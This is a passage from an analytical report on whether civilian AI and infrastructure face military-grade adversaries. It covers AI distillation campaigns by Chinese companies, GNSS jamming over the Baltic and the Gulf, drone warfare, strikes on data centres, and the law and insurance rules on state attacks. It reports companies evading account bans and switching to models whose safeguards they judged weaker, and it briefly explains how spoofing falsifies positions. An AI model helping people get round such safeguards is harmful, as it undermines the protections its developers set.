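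By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and published the number of exchanges for five of them, where an exchange is one request and the model's answer. The daily averages below are calculated by dividing each total by the number of days in the period, assuming the company was active throughout.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
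| Alibaba | May to July (92 days) | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July (92 days) | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Some exchanges also served another purpose. Moonshot, for example, secretly passed customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

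The companies adapted when Anthropic resisted. Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned one large group, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. The Social Design Agency had similarly looked for weaker ad review.

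None of this shows that the Chinese government directed the copying. The strongest official statement comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, which judge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is much weaker than the prosecutors' allegation that the GRU directed CARR, because a government can be aware of what a company does without ordering or funding it.

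The Chinese government could be sheltering the companies if it knew of the fraud and protected them from the consequences. Its commerce ministry has publicly defended the companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against the companies. A government would probably respond this way whether it had directed the companies or only wanted them to do well.

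Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that no intelligence service was in charge. A Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese armed forces, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras, some of them outside military facilities, and Moonshot forwarded the records to Claude. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a system for Chinese police, and other requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. An intelligence service that controlled these operations would presumably have kept such data from an American company.

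Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and would gain from restrictions on them, so its counts are not neutral evidence. The agencies' advisory supports the general accusation, though it may depend partly on data from the same American companies. If the accusations are right, civilian AI is under heavy and persistent pressure from well-funded opponents who adapt to its defences, but who appear to be other civilian companies. This supports the resource view's claim that resources matter, but adds little support for its claim that states are attacking civilian AI.

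### AI inside utilities

In their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), CISA, the NSA and partner agencies in several countries advise utilities to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to keep a way of running the plant if the AI fails, and to send data out to an AI system instead of giving that system a permanent way into the control network. Sending data out would limit the damage if an attacker took over the AI, but it would not prevent false readings from misleading the AI, as in the water tank example.

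The guidance is precautionary and does not establish that anyone has attacked such a system. The investigations of Volt Typhoon, the Iranian campaign and the Minnesota lockouts did not report an attack on an AI component either. One might have gone unrecognised, because a model giving slightly worse advice would be much harder to spot than a pump that had stopped.

The nearest case in Anthropic's report involves members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They had a reason to exaggerate, since they make money by frightening victims. The claim was also about ordinary remote controls, not AI. But utilities could plausibly use AI to manage chargers, because software can shift charging to hours when power is plentiful.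 Someone who controlled that software could shift charging in many homes at once to hours when power is scarce.

### The attackers that AI companies plan for

Some AI companies publish policies on protecting their models' weights that specify which attackers they cover. The ASL-3 security standard that Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new kinds of attack or by recruiting an employee, and a small number of non-state groups with comparable abilities. Anthropic excluded them because it expected the models in question to add little to the harm such attackers could already do.

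Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's five security levels, which correspond to increasingly capable attackers. The highest level it recommended was the fourth, for models that could fully automate AI research. The fifth is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from the same year listed kinds of protection, such as access controls and audits, but did not rank the attackers they should withstand.

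Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, companies should set a security goal that covers non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers they expect. A company that expects a hostile state should therefore plan for one, but the code does not list states in the minimum. AI companies often revise their own policies, so the exclusions may have changed as their models have become more capable.

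In its 2025 standard, Anthropic treated a state that scans the whole internet as an ordinary threat and a state that singles out the company as one it could not promise to stop. People who hold the resource view would also draw the line by how much effort an attacker commits. This distinction implies that a civilian company could face an opponent of military strength. Someone who holds the sector view could reply that a company can leave such opponents out of its plans, and that most companies will never face one.

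A company's freedom to leave hostile intelligence services out of its security plans does not make them less likely to attack it. The reason Anthropic gave for leaving them out also depends on what its models can do. The more a model would help even a leading state, the stronger that state's motive to steal it, and the weaker the case for leaving that state out. An army that left hostile states out of its plans would be ignoring its main enemy, although the Defense Science Board came close to proposing this for most American military equipment.

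## Observations of force and jamming on and beyond the battlefield

Hostile states mostly reach utilities and AI companies through a network or a public product. In Ukraine, each army also jams the other's signals, fires on its equipment and crews, and sees the results every day. If enemies rarely do these things to civilians, that is the best evidence for the sector view.

### Jamming and spoofing of guided weapons

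Many weapons navigate by GNSS, the general name for GPS and its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts. A receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a jammer can drown them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies.

A spoofer broadcasts imitation satellite signals with altered timing, so the receiver calculates a false position. Shifting one signal by a millionth of a second changes the apparent distance to that satellite by 300 metres. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as more dangerous to aircraft than jamming. Crews usually notice jamming at once, but a false position may not set off any warning.

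The record of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS, shows how much jamming can reduce a weapon's success rate. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reports on research into nearly 3,000 of the shells, which Ukrainian troops fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed successful strikes fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August. That drop raises the average number of shells needed for each confirmed hit from about two to about 17.

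Isegoria's blog post *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, who told Congress of a steeper fall in Excalibur's success rate, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Patt may have used a different period or definition of success, but both accounts end at 6%. A Washington Post report, republished in the Sun Journal, cites confidential Ukrainian assessments that put the rate below 10%, and adds that Ukraine stopped using the shells in 2023. Harder targets or poorer observation could explain some of the decline, although the assessments emphasize Russian jamming.

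With Excalibur, an enemy defeated a fielded weapon through its inputs, as Kott expected to happen to battlefield AI. Excalibur doesn't need AI to follow a GPS signal, so the enemy wasn't attacking a model, but a drone that used AI to plan its route from GPS positions would be exposed in the same way.

### Attacks on equipment, links and crews

Drones now do much of the killing at the front. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) estimates that drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets by 2025 and carried out at least 215,000 strikes that summer, about 2,300 a day.

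The drones are also targets. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”* reports that, earlier in the war, the British think tank RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month and that Russia had at least one major electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. These systems mainly targeted drones, and their operators tended to make no coordinated effort to avoid interfering with other equipment.

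An enemy who loses one route of attack tends to try another. Some drones now trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes these drones as impossible to jam and harder to detect. An enemy can still shoot down the drone, cut the cable or look for the pilot, and the Russian unit Rubicon does look for pilots. Armies also use decoys and study captured weapons.

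Nothing in the investigations of American utilities resembles this. The hackers who locked operators out in Minnesota did not physically attack the workers who restarted the pumps by hand. Manual control is a good fallback for a utility largely because its workers are safe, and a drone crew under attack can't assume it will be.

### How quickly each side adapts

An army that attacks the same kind of drone every day soon learns which methods work. Its opponent learns too, because lost drones and missed targets are hard to overlook.

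CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes how Russia develops the Geran, its version of an Iranian attack drone. Troops try improvised changes in combat, factories adopt the successful ones, and engineers quickly drop the rest. The cycle takes weeks rather than years. CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives two estimates of how long the cycle of new drones and new defences takes in both armies. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert, put it at between two weeks and three months, while the war correspondent David Kirichenko thought it usually took a few months and sometimes only a few weeks. A study by the Australian Army Research Centre, which drew on interviews with Ukrainian practitioners and covered events up to mid-2026, found that uncrewed systems had sped up adaptation.

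Patt told Congress that a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. If this is right, and the makers then need D days to field the next version, the weapon works well for 14 ÷ (14 + D) of the time. That is half the time if D is 14 days, 13% if it is 90 days, and 4% if it is a year. If the enemy took 90 days to respond instead of 14, makers who also needed 90 days would have a weapon that works well half the time.

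The same calculation applies to an AI model if its developers have to collect new examples, retrain it and test it before each update. A model that did well in tests could be a poor buy for an army if the update took a year. The enemy may also be adapting faster. According to RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, armies can now reprogram ordinary digital radios for many kinds of jamming that once needed specialised equipment.

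But attackers also adapt rapidly outside war. The Doppelganger campaign and the Russian spies who used AI agents to disguise malware could also test one attempt and quickly try another. Those cycles were probably faster than any at the front, because a rejected ad costs almost nothing to replace. The sector view is stronger for a power station or a waterworks, where an attacker may get only a few chances to see the results of an attempt.

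### Interference with flights over the Baltic

Jamming often reaches people who have no part in a war. In 2025 six Baltic governments gave the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, monthly counts of flights in their airspace affected by interference from Russia. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces them: 23,438 in January, 28,010 in February, 29,877 in March and 41,282 in April. The affected share of flights rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025, and was above 42% in some of the airspace.

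The governments traced the interference to Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. Where they measured it, it was roughly ten to 100,000 times as strong as the strongest satellite signals. They also found that, over four months, a spoofer in Rostov had made 293 flights appear to circle the city.

The interference has continued. Parsonson (2026), in *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country's North Coast*, reports major disruption along Poland's north coast on 63% of days in August 2026. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Sweden recorded 55 incidents affecting civil aviation in 2023, 495 in 2024 and 733 in the first eight months of 2025.

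IATA (2026) found that airlines worldwide reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. Its data from aircraft recorders show a smaller rise in lost GPS signals, from 39.9 to 57.1 per 1,000 flights, or 43%. Crews may have become more likely to report interference, but the two datasets also cover different airlines, and the recorder data may not capture spoofing. Almost all of the increase in lost signals came in 2024, though the 2025 rate is provisional.

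The disruption to airliners is probably a side effect of Russian jamming aimed at other targets. *Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland* (2026), by the Finnish regulator Traficom, links the interference to "self-protection jamming" around assets that Russia considers critical. Such jamming can stop a GPS-guided drone from finding its target. Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* (2024) explains that it can also affect aircraft and ships several hundred kilometres away. Hills, trees and buildings shield people on the ground, but an aircraft 10 km up is in the line of sight of a jammer roughly 400 km away.

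Traficom acknowledges that its monitoring can't establish intent. But ICAO's president wrote to ask what Russia was doing about the interference, and Russia didn't reply by the 30-day deadline. Even if the harm to civil aviation began as a side effect, Russia has knowingly let it continue.

An incident over the North Sea on 9 November 2026 is harder to explain as protection of Russian territory. *140 fly ramt af jamming* (Martinsen, 2026) reports that interference affected more than 140 aircraft for 20 minutes and was centred on a Russian warship escorting three cargo ships. Seven aircraft had navigation problems while approaching Amsterdam, according to *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS. Dutch controllers called deliberate jamming plausible, but nobody has confirmed that the warship was responsible. Its crew might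 have been protecting the convoy, or Russia might have been testing how Europe would respond.

Controllers helped the aircraft land safely, and the authorities said the incident had not endangered anyone. Airliners carry other navigation equipment, and airports have landing aids on the ground that don't use satellites. Jamming that ruins a guided shell may therefore only delay an airliner and give its crew extra work. Crews have less room for error when spoofing happens near the ground. European regulators counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The same article gives an estimate that the true number is 50 times as high, or about 300,000.

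These counts measure how often military jamming reaches civilians, which isn't quite the same as adversarial pressure. An opponent who wanted to mislead an airliner would presumably adapt when the pilots switched to another method of navigation, but people jamming signals to protect a naval base have no reason to. Traficom also regularly finds small jammers that drivers use to hide their vehicles' location. These reach only tens or hundreds of metres, so a state's resources greatly extend the range of the same basic technique.

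### Interference with ships in the Gulf

Some of the interference in the Gulf may have been aimed at civilians. It began before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. JMIC, a naval information centre for merchant ships, attributed interference there in October 2025 to increased military activity. JMIC (2026) then reported higher levels in the Strait of Hormuz in early February, about three weeks before the war.

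The interference rose sharply after the war began. The shipping data company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours, some of which appeared to be at airports or a nuclear power plant. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* estimates 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 98% of them in the Gulf. One ship can account for many events, so the count of ships is a better guide to how many crews had trouble. In May, Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) described about 120 ships whose signals showed them in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, travelling at nearly 50 knots without moving.

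The navigation specialist Ramsey Faragher told Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, that Iran was probably trying to deny ships the use of the strait, while neighbouring countries had switched on their defences against drones. If so, Iran was targeting merchant ships and its neighbours were disrupting them by accident. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* also suggests that Gulf states may have jammed signals along their own shores to divert Iranian drones. A friendly government's jamming could therefore leave a ship's captain, or any software that steers by GPS, unable to determine a position.

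No count separates Iranian interference from other interference, so nobody can say how much of Iran's was aimed at civilians. The affected ships were mostly tankers, bulk carriers and container ships, the types that normally use the strait, so this pattern fits either explanation.

### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that AWS at first mentioned only "objects" that had caused sparks and fire at one site. On 2 March it attributed the damage to drones and reported structural damage and interrupted power.

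The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes AWS saying the damage impaired services for businesses, banks and government bodies. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking and payments, and other accounts add ride-sharing and food delivery. AWS expected a long recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later that month, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reports that AWS did not confirm whether the second incident directly damaged a data centre.

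Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reports that Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. Cloud data centres run a good deal of commercial AI, so an enemy state had used force against equipment that civilian AI depends on. However, the strikes would have stopped a payroll program as well as a chatbot, so they don't show whether Iran was interested in any particular model.

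The data centres were also not purely civilian. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news article, reports that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. According to *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. That may have been the real motive or a later justification, but it doesn't explain the direct hits in the UAE. Whether hosting military work would make the site a lawful target is a separate question.

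The damage to the Bahrain site also affected ordinary customers of the same cloud service, even if the site counts as a military target with a civilian owner, as some of Volt Typhoon's victims might. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, which many civilian organisations can do at some cost, but a unit defending a stretch of front has to keep its equipment working there.

### War or military ownership

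In the strongest version of the sector view, force and constant contact with the enemy are normal in war and exceptional elsewhere. The evidence on force supports this. But "in war" and "military" don't mean the same thing, and comparing them requires evidence from civilian systems in wartime and military systems in peacetime.

| Owner | In or near a war | At peace |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Strikes and jamming in Ukraine | Hidden break-in at the Army National Guard |
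| Civilian | Strikes on Gulf data centres and Ukrainian power stations, jamming of ships | Hidden break-ins at utilities, jamming of flights over the Baltic |

The methods change little down each column, where the owner differs, but a great deal across each row. This supports treating war as the dividing line, at least for the use of force. Russia has missiles that could reach a Polish waterworks and has not fired them at one, so a lack of resources doesn't explain the restraint either. A better explanation is what the Russian government permits, given the retaliation it would expect.

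Jamming fits the pattern less well because it affects flights over countries that are at peace. For an airline, the distance to the nearest jammer matters more than whether its own country is at war. Jamming is cheap, its damage is usually reversible, and its users can call it self-defence, so a government may expect little punishment for it.

The table also doesn't show how often each kind of attack happens. An enemy may well strike a given military vehicle far more often than a given office. Most of Ukraine's drones fly at the front, where few civilian systems operate. To separate the effect of ownership from that of location, researchers would need to compare military and civilian equipment at the same distance from the same front. If an ambulance service and an artillery unit a few kilometres behind the line lost radios and vehicles at similar rates, ownership would matter very little.

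A reasonable defence of the sector view is that armies exist to operate in wars. Suppose a country is at war in one year out of 50. Its waterworks runs every year, so only 2% of its service falls in wartime, while an air-defence system may do nearly all of its important work in that one year. In such a country, whether a system is military is a good predictor of whether it will face force when people most need it. It is a much worse predictor in Kharkiv, where the waterworks also has to operate during the war, and for an army's payroll software, which does most of its work in peacetime.

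If the important difference is between war and peace, rather than between military and civilian ownership, we can learn as little about how AI will perform in battle from years of good service on a peacetime military base as from years in a civilian company. An AI system that had kept a Ukrainian power company running through jamming and missile strikes might have a more relevant record than one that an army had used only in exercises.

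## Laws, regulations and insurance rulings on state attacks against civilians

Lawmakers, regulators, judges and insurers have had to decide whether to treat a civilian organisation differently when its attacker is a government. Most still distinguish between civilian and military targets, though how they do so and their reasons vary. Their decisions help determine who is a lawful target, who pays for the damage and who must provide the defence. These decisions are poor evidence of how attackers behave, because governments sometimes break rules they have accepted.

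### When a civilian site becomes a lawful target

International humanitarian law requires the parties to an armed conflict to direct their operations only at military objectives, a rule known as the principle of distinction. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats the main rules on attacks as binding on every state, including those that never joined the protocol.

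Whether a site is a military objective depends on what it does, so even a privately owned telephone exchange could qualify while it carries an army's orders. But the International Committee of the Red Cross argues in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts* (2019) that not every military use has this effect. Armies send messages through the same cables, satellites and routers as everyone else, so much of the internet would lose its protection if any military use were enough.

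A dual-use site that meets the test loses its protection from direct attack, but the attacker must still take precautions and must not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage it expects. In the ICRC's view, that harm includes indirect effects, such as the deaths of intensive-care patients after a cyber operation cuts off a hospital's electricity.

The second part of the test requires that an attack bring a definite military advantage. An ICRC factsheet gives the example of a cable that carries military data. Cutting it might bring no definite advantage, because the data could take another route. The same reasoning could protect a data centre if the army using it can quickly move its software to another site.

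Iran struck Amazon data centres, and its Revolutionary Guard justified the Bahrain strike by citing the site's military work. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that a commercial data centre could become a military objective if it materially supported intelligence work, planning or AI-enabled targeting. It adds that this would not make Iran's strikes lawful, because there is too little public evidence. Iran would have needed to know what the buildings contained, and cloud companies rarely disclose that.

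A bank could therefore lose some legal protection because it unknowingly shares computing infrastructure with a military. The ICRC suggests that governments separate military from civilian networks in peacetime. This would help the bank but be expensive for armies that rent commercial computing because it is cheap. According to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, the ICRC asked states in July 2026 to work on better protection for data centres that military operations might endanger.

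### Which cyber operations count as attacks

Most of the detailed protections apply only to an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Governments disagree about whether switching off a computer counts as violence. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states had mentioned the question in their published positions. Twelve would count as attacks at least some operations that stop a system from working without physically damaging it. Six broadly require physical harm or something equivalent, and the other six had not taken a clear view.

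Israel is in the narrower group. It would count cutting the power to a military airfield as an attack if this was likely to make an aircraft crash, but not the loss of power alone. France is in the broader group and counts an operation that stops equipment from providing its service, even temporarily. If the July lockouts in Minnesota took place as part of an armed conflict, a lockout that stopped a pump for two hours could be an attack under the French reading. Under the Israeli reading, lockouts that caused flooding at some utilities might count, but one that only blanked a screen would not.

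The protocol separately protects waterworks. It forbids parties to attack, destroy, remove or render useless objects that civilians need to survive, including drinking water installations. The ICRC says this protection holds whatever form the harmful operation takes, so the dispute over "attack" matters less for water than for banking. Lawyers could still argue over whether a short stoppage renders a waterworks useless.

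These rules apply only in armed conflict, so they did not restrict Volt Typhoon's peacetime break-ins. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it or why may also be unable to tell whether they apply. The ICRC notes that attackers can't claim the same ignorance, since they know whom they work for. If the Revolutionary Guard was behind the July lockouts, as American intelligence agencies reportedly believe, the special status of waterworks did not deter it.

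The status of data is even less settled, and it could matter a good deal for AI. Only 11 states have addressed whether data counts as an object that the law can protect. Seven think it does, two think it doesn't, and two want further study. Biggio and Kastelic imagine an army using malware to start fires at two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records. Everyone would call this an attack because the buildings would burn. But if data isn't an object, only the buildings and machines count as objects. If it is, the social security records are civilian objects too, and the army may not target them.

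The learned weights of an AI model are also data. On the narrower view, a state that deleted a utility's model without damaging the servers might not have attacked any object, unless it could foresee harm to people or equipment. Even the broader view may not protect the model, because the usual examples of protected civilian data are medical, tax and bank records. A government that wants to protect civilian AI in wartime would do well to state its position before a war begins.

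### Nuclear plants and enemies of the United States

The American regulation 10 CFR 50.13 explicitly exempts a civilian company applying to build a nuclear reactor from having to include features specifically to protect it from attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The company also does not have to design against American weapons that US forces use or deploy. CustomsMobile's online copy of the rule, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, gives this wording and dates the rule to September 1967.

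The rule arose from a dispute over a plant at Turkey Point in Florida, whose opponents pointed to its closeness to Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, argued that defending the country was the job of the armed forces and that nobody could practicably build a commercial plant to withstand the full range of modern weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exemption in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has kept the exemption and repeats it in its newer licensing rules for reactors (NRC, *Attacks and destructive acts*; CustomsMobile).

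Plant owners must still defend against a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers that a plant's security must be able to stop. Section 73.1 of the same regulations describes well-trained and dedicated attackers, willing to kill or die, who may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an employee. The NRC added a cyber attack to the threat in 2007. In that revision, it considered what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It keeps the details of the threat secret, including the number of attackers.

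These two rules overlap. Suppose a foreign government sent a small team of commandos whose numbers and weapons matched the design basis threat. The exemption means the owner would not have had to design the plant against an enemy government, but its guards should still be able to stop that team. The exemption matters mainly for attackers stronger than the design basis threat, such as an air force. In practice, the division of labour therefore depends largely on the attacker's strength, which is consistent with the resource view. But the owner's duty is limited because it is a private company, which fits the sector view better.

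Cyber attacks fit this arrangement less well. Guards can recognize an air force, but an engineer who finds an intruder in a control system may not learn for months whether a government sent them. The owner's security controls also have to apply to criminals and spies alike. Since 2009 the NRC has required plants to protect important digital systems against cyber attacks up to and including the design basis threat. The operations at the top of RAND's scale might well exceed that threat, and the armed forces could not intercept them before they reached the plant.

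### Merck's claim after NotPetya

Insurers have long declined to pay for war damage, partly because they cannot estimate the risk. In June 2017, an attack with malware called NotPetya raised the question of how far this refusal extends. The attackers broke into a Ukrainian accounting software company and hid the malware in its updates. NotPetya demanded a ransom, like ordinary criminal malware, but it left infected machines unusable.

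The American drug company Merck used the software in Ukraine. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, records that NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and over 40,000 in all. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

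Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' review *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026). The policies covered damage to data and software but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Most of the insurers cited that exclusion and refused to pay. By the time of the appeal, several had settled and $699,475,000 was still in dispute.

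The insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will. The trial court rejected this in December 2021, and the appeal court upheld that ruling in May 2023. New Jersey courts read insurance exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. It did not apply to a cyber attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers, even if a government was behind it. The courts therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible, and the appeal judges declined to say which other cyber attacks the exclusion might cover.

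The ruling does not require insurers to pay civilian victims in every case. The judges discussed an older case in which a milk-processing plant about five miles from Saigon burned down during the Vietnam War after an aircraft dropped a flare. The plant was civilian and nobody had aimed at it, but its insurer did not have to pay because the flare was part of a military operation.

The judges treated NotPetya as separate from any armed conflict, which is open to question. Russia had been backing separatists in a war in eastern Ukraine since 2014, and the attack began at a Ukrainian company. A court that gave these facts more weight might have seen the attack as part of the war and Merck as a bystander, like the milk plant. The law firm Simmons & Simmons thinks an English court might well reach a different conclusion on the same analysis.

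New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but never ruled on it. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reports that the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the hearing. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal.

### Lloyd's exclusions and the return of war cover

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups called syndicates sell specialist insurance. In August 2022, before the appeal ruling, it told syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting in March 2023. At a minimum, these policies must exclude losses from war and losses from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or ability to function.

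Lloyd's was mainly worried about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the losses instead come from a single attack that has a 1% chance each year of hitting every company, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

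A criminal's malware could also hit all 1,000 companies, so this reasoning doesn't fully explain why Lloyd's singled out states. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a notice from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, acknowledges that states are not the only source of this risk and that many state attacks do not pose it. Turk argues that a state may want to disrupt another country and may therefore design an attack to cause widespread failure.

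Turk sorts the exclusions into seven types. The table shows the effect of the first four. "Covered" means only that that type of exclusion would not prevent payment.

| Type | State attack that is part of a war | State attack outside war that cripples a country | Lesser state attack outside war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| 3 | Excluded | Covered outside the crippled country | Covered |
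| 4 | Covered outside the warring countries | Covered outside the crippled country | Covered |

Type 5 resembles Type 2 or 3 but defines a crippling attack differently. Type 6 was a temporary exception, and Type 7 policies have an inadequate exclusion or none. Lloyd's has barred Types 4 and 7 from new cyber policies since January 2025 at the latest.

The choice between Type 2 and Type 3 could matter a great deal in an attack like NotPetya. If an insurer proved that Russia was responsible and that the attack had crippled Ukraine, a company like Merck would lose all its cover under Type 2, but only its cover for damage in Ukraine under Type 3. If the attack counted as part of a war, the company would lose all its cover under either type.

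Ordinary state espionage usually remains insurable. *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus* (Rosanes, 2026) discusses American charges that 17 Iranians broke into 144 universities and at least 42 companies, often for the Revolutionary Guard. Outside war, the most common Lloyd's wording excludes an attack only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a state, which these break-ins probably did not have.

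It is less clear whether insurance would cover the July water attacks. They were far too small to cripple the United States, so a utility with a Type 2 or 3 policy should have cover if they were separate from the war with Iran. If they were part of the war, the policy would exclude them, however small the damage. A town's claim for a broken pump could therefore depend on what officers in Tehran intended, and the town might have to wait to find out. The insurer usually has to prove that a state was responsible, but Simmons & Simmons point out that this takes time, and that nobody has tested how severe or long-lasting an impairment must be for an exclusion to apply.

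Insurers have begun to sell the missing cover separately, which Lloyd's allows. In April, Canopius (2026) launched a policy for state attacks that form part of a physical war or significantly impair a country. *Antares backs affirmative cyber war cover for US essential-services providers* (Musselwhite, 2026), published in July, describes a similar product for American power, water and gas operators. A customer that bought matching ordinary and war cover would have less reason to care who attacked it, since one policy or the other should pay.

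However, Antares and its partners cap the total amount for each client and for all clients together. An earlier product from Markel offered up to $5 million for indirect losses from an act of war, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That is less than half of 1% of what Merck claimed. Insurers now seem willing to sell cover for some state attacks against civilians, provided they can limit their potential losses.

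### Who may respond and who can afford to

The armed forces of a country at war may attack the enemy's military objectives, including the unit that is jamming or hacking them, but a utility has no such right. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally prohibits breaking into someone else's computer and makes no exception for victims who retaliate. The utility can disconnect equipment, remove the intruder and call the FBI. A platform can delete accounts, and a company can ask a court for control of an attacker's internet domains. Disrupting Volt Typhoon's botnet required action by the FBI and the Justice Department.

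The law also limits how governments can respond. The UN Charter lets a state use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", which the ICRC warns against confusing with an "attack" within a war. An operation that stopped a water pump might count as an "attack" but fall well short of an "armed attack". If no war was under way, the victim's government probably could not lawfully respond with missiles.

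A utility's engineer who hacked the enemy's army during a war could also lose legal protection from attack, because civilians are lawful targets for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The law thus discourages civilians from fighting back partly to keep them safe, but this leaves them dependent on a government that may have other priorities.

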